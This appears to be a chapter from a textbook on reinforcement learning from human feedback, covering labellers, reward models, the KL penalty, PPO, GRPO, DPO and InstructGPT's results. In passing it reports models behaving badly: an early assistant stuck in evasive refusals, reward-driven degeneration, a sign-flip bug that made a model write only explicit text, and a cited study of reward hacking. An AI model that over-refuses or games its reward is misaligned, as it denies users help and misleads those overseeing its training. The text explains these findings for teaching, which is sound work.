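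The two companies also gave different amounts of guidance. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, and told labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what the words meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". Its workers still often preferred answers with broken web links.

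### Who the labellers were, and how often they agreed

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90 per cent had a degree. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American, at 17 per cent. Most of Anthropic's data came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and at one point about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of it.

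| Who compared answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers, with each other | 72.6% |
| A second InstructGPT group, who produced no training data | 77.3% |
| OpenAI researchers, with each other, in the earlier summarisation project | 73% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with its crowdworkers | about 63% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose every labeller has the same probability q of picking the answer that most people would pick. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6 per cent corresponds to a q of about 0.84, and 63 per cent to about 0.75. Some pairs are easy and others are close to a coin toss, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that roughly 16 to 25 per cent of individual choices go against the majority.

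High agreement between labellers doesn't prove that their choices are good. InstructGPT's second group of labellers agreed more often than the first, although OpenAI had screened only the first. Labellers can also agree because they share a shortcut. In the 2019 summarisation work, those who used copying as a quick test of accuracy would often have agreed with each other.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns more than the habits of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had trained on. So most of what the models learned carried over to other labellers, at least to those the same company had hired and instructed.

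### How far AI judges have replaced people

*Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had an AI model make the harmlessness comparisons, using a list of written principles. This was partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. According to the paper, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving such replies for the rest of a conversation.

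By 2026, open developers can do without new human comparisons, as Chang and colleagues did for Rufus-Air. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. A GPT model judged 125,000 of them, and 10,000 are longer conversations. The other 125,000 needed no judge, because the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters always counts as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. Its developers use preference training mainly to improve the model's abilities, whereas earlier work presented it mainly as a way to match human values.

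The largest companies still pay for human judgements. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, but that results are mixed for preferences, and that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In his lecture, he puts a typical contract at about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want.

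The Manning edition of the book gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Suppose each person picks the better answer 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three people is then right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine 95 per cent. Now suppose an AI judge is right 85 per cent of the time, but all its mistakes favour the longer answer. It is more accurate than any one person, but asking it nine times repeats the same mistakes, and a reward model trained on its choices learns to favour length. People also share biases, including a liking for answers that agree with them, so the difference is one of degree.

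The evidence on AI judges fits this rule fairly well. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and other work in which even the best judges had systematic biases. A good test score doesn't guarantee a good judge either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that one reward model scored higher on a standard benchmark than the large Qwen model chosen as the judge, but language models trained on that reward model's scores were significantly worse in early experiments.

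Developers can also have an AI judge mark each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for the task. Because the criteria are written down, people can read them and object to them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two main kinds of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. It cites reports that rubrics work better for following instructions, but notes that the two had rarely been compared directly in expert fields, because the same experts had seldom given both kinds of feedback on the same tasks.

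### From choices to scores

The next step is to turn the choices into scores, whoever makes them. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because larger ones needed a lot of compute and were sometimes unstable to train.

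The training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of the difference between the scores, which equals a softmax over the two scores. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, with the labeller's choice in place of the next token.

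Suppose the reward model gives "Bats are not blind" a score of 1.5 and "Yes, bats are blind and find their way by sound alone" a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the first answer with probability 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller picks the first answer and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller picks the second.

| Difference in scores | Probability that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
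|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss when a person picks the lower-scoring answer exceeds the loss when they pick the higher-scoring one by exactly the difference in scores, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The gradient works as it does for tokens. When the scores differ by 1, picking the higher-scoring answer pushes them apart with a strength of 0.27, and picking the lower-scoring answer pushes them together with a strength of 0.73.

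The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with the same probability, each score gap is about 1, so A is about 2 points above C and must beat it with probability 0.88. No set of scores can fit people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

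Labellers only compare answers that respond to the same prompt, so we could even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. If an answer about bats scores 2 and a poem scores 1, the answer isn't necessarily better than the poem. No particular score means "acceptable" either. If a labeller sees two false answers and picks the more readable one, training raises that answer's score just as it would raise the score of a true answer.

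The size of the difference between two scores is informative if the reward model is well calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated, so when two scores differed by 1, people chose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Predicting people's choices gets harder as the answers improve. One reward model predicted 74 per cent of choices between answers from the first assistant, 70 per cent for answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67 per cent for answers from assistants trained with RLHF.

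A reward model can also score a wrong answer far above the right one. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose the right answer 86 per cent of the time, but its three worst mistakes all concerned honesty. In one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The better answer admits to not knowing, and the worse one is a polished explanation with wrong numbers. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written the explanation themselves, and the reward model had trained only on answers by language models, which may be why the error was so large.

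### When labellers want different things

Suppose the prompt is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and 60 per cent of labellers always prefer an answer that supports immigration while 40 per cent always prefer one that opposes it. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The difference would be the same if every labeller found the answers almost equally good and picked the supportive one 60 per cent of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish deep division from near indifference.

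A base model trained on text with this split would write both answers, in proportions of 60 to 40. A model trained only to get the highest score would write the supporting answer every time, even if the reward model had fitted the labellers' choices perfectly. (The KL penalty softens this.)

Adding a neutral answer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both groups rank it second. Then 60 per cent of labellers favour the answer closer to support in each of the three pairs, and the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for support, 0 for neutral and −0.27 for opposition. Support gets the top score even though 40 per cent of the labellers like it least. An ordinary majority vote would produce the same winner. That seems fair enough for choosing the nicer of two poems, but it is less attractive when a small group bears the consequences. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a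 minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

The strength of people's preferences is usually lost as well. Anthropic's interface let workers record how much they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

Some conflicts are easier to resolve because the prompt indicates which standard applies. In Anthropic's data, a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa, since the most helpful answer to a bank robber is also the most harmful. But reward models trained on both kinds of data could do well on both, perhaps by first identifying the type of request and then scoring the answer accordingly. The conflict reduced accuracy less in larger models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness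 fell by 7.4 per cent for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5 per cent for one with 52 billion.

That solution doesn't work when two people disagree about the same answers to a question about immigration, because the prompt doesn't indicate whose standard to use. Developers may not notice the disagreement. OpenAI, for example, had most of its comparisons labelled by only one person each to save money.

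No method of combining the choices avoids this problem entirely. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to train one system that suits everybody, and suggest models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. They acknowledge that InstructGPT learned the preferences of the labellers, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

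### What a reward model inherits

Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can end up with different values, because each starts as a language model that already has leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about "the worst thing ever". The answers came from dictionaries psychologists use to measure *agency*, which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

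When prompted for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for something bad. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages differed by about 0.4 times the spread of the ranks. Statisticians call this a medium effect, and the two groups' ranks still overlap a lot. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random one from the higher group would beat a random one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

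The Llama-based models favour agency more than the Gemma-based models do, but they don't put it first overall. Among the ten highest-scoring words for the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The influence of the starting point is especially clear in two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

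To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues went back to the language models. In small versions of Llama and Gemma, the probabilities of 82 agency and communion nouns showed the same split, both after instruction tuning and before it. They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the words that best distinguish the two instruction-tuned models. Simply subtracting log-probabilities would pick out junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted the difference by how probable the word is:

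D = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.50, D is 0.63. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, D is almost zero. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

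The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. With a second collection, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data shrank the gap, and it took around 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. Anthropic collected about that many for helpfulness in 2022, so the amount is feasible.

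Other results are less encouraging. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after training on the largest amount of data. Two reward models by other developers still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method was designed to preserve much of the original language model, so it may have preserved its leanings too.

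These training runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the tuning that followed. The evidence that the split begins in pretraining comes from the probabilities in the pretrained versions. One-word answers are also an unusual test, since people wouldn't choose an assistant by them. Still, the gap could plausibly last. Bhatia and colleagues found that the answers in standard preference pairs rarely differ in stance, so training on them would do little to change a reward model's initial leaning.

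A base model's leanings can therefore affect the finished assistant in two ways. The language model that developers are training already has them, and the KL penalty helps preserve them. The reward model that scores its answers may have them too.

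## Optimising for the reward while staying close to the starting model

Once a reward model can score answers, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Training for the score alone tends to go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment with no other constraint, its continuations degenerated into strings like "instantly easily easily easily". The KL penalty counters this by keeping the model close to the starting model, normally the model after SFT.

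### The objective and its solution

Let P₀(y | x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and let P(y | x) be the same probability for the model in training. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(P, P₀)

Both terms are averages over answers that the model in training writes. The KL divergence is the average of ln [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]. If the model always gives the same answer, and the starting model gave that answer with probability 0.10, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory, from which Ziegler and colleagues, among others, adapted it for language models.

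The best possible P has a simple form:

P\*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β ln (P\*/P₀) + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. P₀ cancels out, leaving:

β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(P, P\*)

The first term doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when P equals P\*.

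Suppose a user asks for help with some code and the model has three possible answers, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies their starting probabilities by 7.39, 1 and 0.14, then divides each product by their sum, 1.38.

| Answer | Reward | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Evasive | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Insulting | −2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
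| Average reward | | −0.40 | 1.01 | 1.80 |
| KL divergence, nats | | 0 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

With β = 1, always giving the helpful answer would bring a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The mixture in the table does better, with 1.01 − 0.69 = 0.32. Adding 100 to all three rewards would leave the best mixture unchanged, because Z would grow by the same factor as each answer's weight. This is convenient because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

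Suppose there were a fourth answer, just as helpful as the first but with a starting probability of one in a billion. Its probability would rise to about five in a billion with β = 1 and nine in a billion with β = 0.5. Two answers with the same reward keep their original probability ratio whatever β is, so this one would stay a hundred million times less likely than the first.

The penalty is also much smaller for suppressing something the model often does than for introducing something it almost never does. Dropping the insulting answer and sharing its probability between the other two in proportion adds only 0.36 nats, whereas giving the one-in-a-billion answer half of the time would add 9.7. To a first approximation, then, feedback reweights what pretraining (and SFT) already made possible.

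### How strong the penalty is

The penalty protects a minority's preferred answer only if β is fairly large. In the earlier question about stopping immigration, 60 per cent of labellers preferred the supportive answer, and the scores differed by 0.41. If the starting model also writes the supportive answer 60 per cent of the time, the solution with β = 1 raises this to 69 per cent. With β = 0.1 it becomes 98.9 per cent, and with β = 0.02 the opposing answer practically disappears.

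InstructGPT set β to 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values, and labellers gave the best ratings to models trained with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings to those trained with β = 0 or β = 2. Bai and colleagues used only 0.001. Their models' divergence from the starting model usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward, and they suspected they could have left it out.

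Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. That is a large shift for a method meant to stay close to the starting model. Taking many answers from the starting model and keeping only the top one in 22,000 produces the same divergence.

By 2026 some developers had dropped the penalty. Chang and colleagues set it to zero for Rufus-Air's reasoning training and most of its coding training. Programs check the answers in those stages, so there is less need to keep the model where a learned reward is accurate. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several studies that got better results with β = 0. But *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that removing the penalty is often unwise, because the penalty helps prevent incoherent text.

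The penalty keeps the writing fluent but doesn't make it good. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model went on writing natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training, so they found the problem only after it had finished.

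### One round of PPO

Nobody can compute P\* directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approach it in small steps, and the classic algorithm for this is *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO. It uses four models: the language model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a *value model*, also called a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. One round for InstructGPT went like this:

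1. The program draws 512 prompts, and the language model writes an answer to each.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The program also charges the KL penalty token by token, as β times the logarithm of the token's current probability divided by its starting probability. Suppose "Bats are not blind." scores 1.5 and is now three times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty for the whole answer is 0.02 × ln 3 = 0.02, which leaves 1.48.
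3. The value model's predictions provide a standard of comparison. If it predicted 1.00 before the first token, the answer did better than expected by 0.48. This difference is the *advantage*. (In practice, the program calculates an advantage for every token and may blend several predictions.)
4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, but only up to a point. If "Bats" had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote the answer, the incentive to raise it stops at 0.36, and the incentive to lower it stops at 0.24.
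5. The program also trains the value model to predict better. It then discards the answers and starts again with new prompts.

The limit in step 4 is called *clipping*. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and A is the advantage, PPO maximises the average of:

min [ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range extends 20 per cent either side of 1.

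Clipping compares the model with itself at the start of the current round, which limits how fast it changes, while the KL penalty compares it with the original starting model, which limits how far it moves overall. Clipping alone would not keep the model close to its starting point, because small changes compound over many rounds. InstructGPT's training had 256,000 answers, or 500 rounds, and a probability that rose by 20 per cent in just 100 of them would be multiplied by about 80 million.

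PPO only approximates the ideal solution. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal solution's reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

The value model takes up a lot of memory, and a popular variant, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), omits it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chang and colleagues, who used a close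 relative of GRPO with 16 answers per prompt, therefore skipped groups with no right answers or more than 80 per cent right.

### When rare behaviour becomes common

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model writes. If an answer had a probability of one in a billion on every prompt, its chance of appearing among InstructGPT's 256,000 training answers would have been about 1 in 4,000.

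But long training can get around this. Suppose a good answer requires nine steps in a row, and the model takes each one with probability 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of one in a billion. If easier tasks reward the steps separately and the probability of each rises to 0.9, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.39, although the model may never have written it before.

The penalty may not prevent this, because developers can change the starting model they measure it from. Suppose the one-in-a-billion answer in the coding example has a reward of 3 instead of 2. With β = 1, one full run of training multiplies its odds against the ordinary helpful answer by only 2.7. The developer can then make the trained model the new starting model and train again. After 10 such runs the rare answer has only 0.02 per cent of the probability, but after 19 it has 64 per cent. *Gradient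 Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that k such runs have the same ideal solution as one run with β/k. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using such resets when a model's scores suddenly dropped or its divergence jumped.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can produce new reasoning strategies. They pretrained a small model on an invented language with rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter and got a reward only if that letter was right. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the space allowed, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

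Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of them and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems in those groups within 16 attempts. SFT on the model's own successful answers brought faster improvement at first but then levelled off, because the model copied any invalid steps in answers that were correct by luck. GRPO made such steps less likely when they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

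Pretraining still mattered, as reinforcement learning mostly failed to produce the shortcuts when the pretraining text contained just as many reductions but fewer in a row. The researchers then repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. In four groups of 40 hard problems, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024.

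Other evidence favours the view that training only reweights what the model can already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but lost some it had solved only occasionally. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly reconciles the two views by following individual problems. Some unsolvable problems did become solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total still fell. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts solved all of them after training in stages.

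These tasks are all puzzles, mathematics or logic, where a program checks the answer. The reweighting picture probably holds better for ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as one would expect if training makes only small changes to the starting model. They tentatively suggest that this pattern might mark the range in which RLHF selects among existing behaviours instead of teaching new skills. Long reinforcement learning on agent tasks is much more likely to go beyond that range, and I would not expect good behaviour in the starting model to guarantee much there.

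### From the same solution to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for P\* also works backwards. Any language model P is the ideal solution for some reward, namely:

r(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z is the part nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is:

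loss = −ln σ(β ln [P(A) / P₀(A)] − β ln [P(B) / P₀(B)])

Here σ is the logistic function. This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores, so training needs no separate reward model. In the example with β = 1, the logarithm is 1.68 for the helpful answer and −0.32 for the evasive one. The difference is 2, the same as the difference in their rewards.

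At the start of training P equals P₀, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β × σ(−difference). With β = 1 that strength is 0.50 at first and 0.12 once the difference reaches 2, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly has less influence as its difference grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

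The loss depends only on how far the two probabilities have moved relative to each other, so it can be low even when both fall. Suppose the only comparison is between the helpful and the evasive answer. Training could take the helpful answer from 0.10 to 0.05 and the evasive one from 0.60 to 0.04. The difference would again be about 2 and the loss about 0.13, the same as in the good solution, but the insulting answer would now have a probability of 0.91. Comparisons that include the insulting answer would prevent this, but no dataset covers every bad answer. With PPO, the model would soon write the insulting answer during training and get a low score for it.

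### When developers choose which

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs no value model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it also worked at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time.

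The main drawback of DPO is that its comparisons are usually fixed in advance. As the model improves, it writes answers unlike any in the data, and nobody has judged those. One remedy is to repeat a cycle in which the current model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and DPO trains the model on those comparisons. This usually works better than a single pass over old comparisons. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments to find out why and concluded that a key factor is the separate preference model that does the judging. DPO may therefore lose some performance by leaving out the reward model.

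*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers a reasonable rule of thumb, which is to use DPO for feedback that has already been collected and PPO when the model needs to explore. Cost can also affect the choice. Live reinforcement learning was expensive for the research agent described in *OffSeeker* (2026), so its developers had the agent attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. Many developers use both methods, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes recipes that include DPO and reinforcement learning as typical.

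### What InstructGPT demonstrated

InstructGPT remains the classic demonstration of the whole method. Labellers preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and still 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt contained examples of how to follow instructions. Labellers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT. The final training run for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

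People can prefer an answer that is false or offensive, so Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which are easy to answer with a popular myth, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense. The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter versions. Higher scores are better, except for toxicity.

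| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
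| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The gain in truthfulness is large, and almost all of it came from reinforcement learning, not from the demonstrations. But its size depends on the prompt. The final model gave true and informative answers 2.7 times as often as GPT-3 here, but 2.2 and 1.3 times as often with two other prompts. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models invented facts 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. However, the small version that people preferred to the giant GPT-3 was slightly worse at avoiding myths than the GPT-3 model of its own size, with 29.7 per cent truthful answers on TruthfulQA against 31.2 per cent.

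On toxicity, InstructGPT mostly became better at following instructions. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same with no instruction, and much more toxic when told to be offensive. This fits the labelling instructions, which prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement in tests for social bias.

The lower rows show that after plain PPO, the model was much worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reversed most of it by mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text into each step, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning answer. This doubled the training time and hardly changed labellers' preferences. With the mixture, the SQuAD score fully recovered in this version of the test and the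 HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, while the DROP and translation scores stayed somewhat lower.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work nearly as well as the pretraining updates. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β a hundredfold, to 2, and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover. This is probably because the program measures the penalty only on the model's answers to the training prompts, which came from customers. A model can stay close to its starting point on those answers while drifting on other kinds of text, and the pretraining updates cover a much wider range of text.

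## Comparing the model before and after feedback

To find out what post-training has changed, researchers give the same test to a base model and its post-trained version. This is tricky because the two models are suited to different kinds of prompt.

### A fair comparison

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted people's choices in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The researchers first gave each model its usual format, plain text for base models and marked-up chat for post-trained ones. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, or 9.7 wins for every loss. The format alone might have caused this, so they repeated the test with both models on plain text, and again with both on the chat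 format. The base models still won 5.0 and 5.3 times as often as they lost, so the format explains only part of the difference.

The comparison also requires both models to give most of their probability to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". Shapira and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of these answers to add up to 100 per cent. If a model gave them 6 and 2 per cent, rescaling would produce 75 and 25 per cent, even though the model had given 92 per cent to other responses. The researchers therefore left out pairs of models in which either model gave the permitted answers a combined probability of less than 80 per cent on average. When the prompt ended in an unfinished line of computer data that lacked only the decision, the permitted answers got about 90 per cent. With looser endings, they got less than 10 per cent.

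Even the order of the options can change a model's answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. The base version of Olmo 2 answered "AI" for 89 per cent of short chat messages with the two options in one order, and for none with the order reversed. He averaged the scores over both orders.

Even a fair comparison of the first and last versions can't show which stage of post-training caused a difference. A few developers also publish the versions in between, so researchers can find the stage at which a change first appeared.

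### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, built Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether a string of letters was an English word. The participant in the paper's example answered that "seaplane" was not a word, and a good model of people has to allow for such mistakes.

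A language model reads the transcript and, at each response, assigns a probability to what the person did. The loss is the same as in pretraining. Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on plain text, because even the post-trained models did worse with their own chat formats. The base model had a lower loss than its post-trained counterpart in almost every pairing. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images.

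These effects are consistent but small. If the losses followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model exceeds one from the base model 53 per cent of the time. Some people are presumably harder to predict than others, though, which widens the spread of losses for both models and lowers d. The gap has also grown, rising for instruction-tuned Qwen models from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people.

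An obvious explanation is that post-trained models are overconfident. Suppose 70 per cent of people press the left key. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.93. Both models' top guess is "left", so both are right 70 per cent of the time. If post-training only made the probabilities more extreme, accuracy would stay the same.

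Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that the post-trained models were also less accurate. Overconfidence therefore can't be the only cause of the extra loss, but it may still be a large one, because lower accuracy doesn't show how much of that loss comes from wrong guesses. Fitting a temperature to each model before comparing the losses would help to separate the effect of overconfidence from that of wrong guesses.

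Further training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what the training rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such transcripts, and it predicted people better even on new tasks (d = 0.28).

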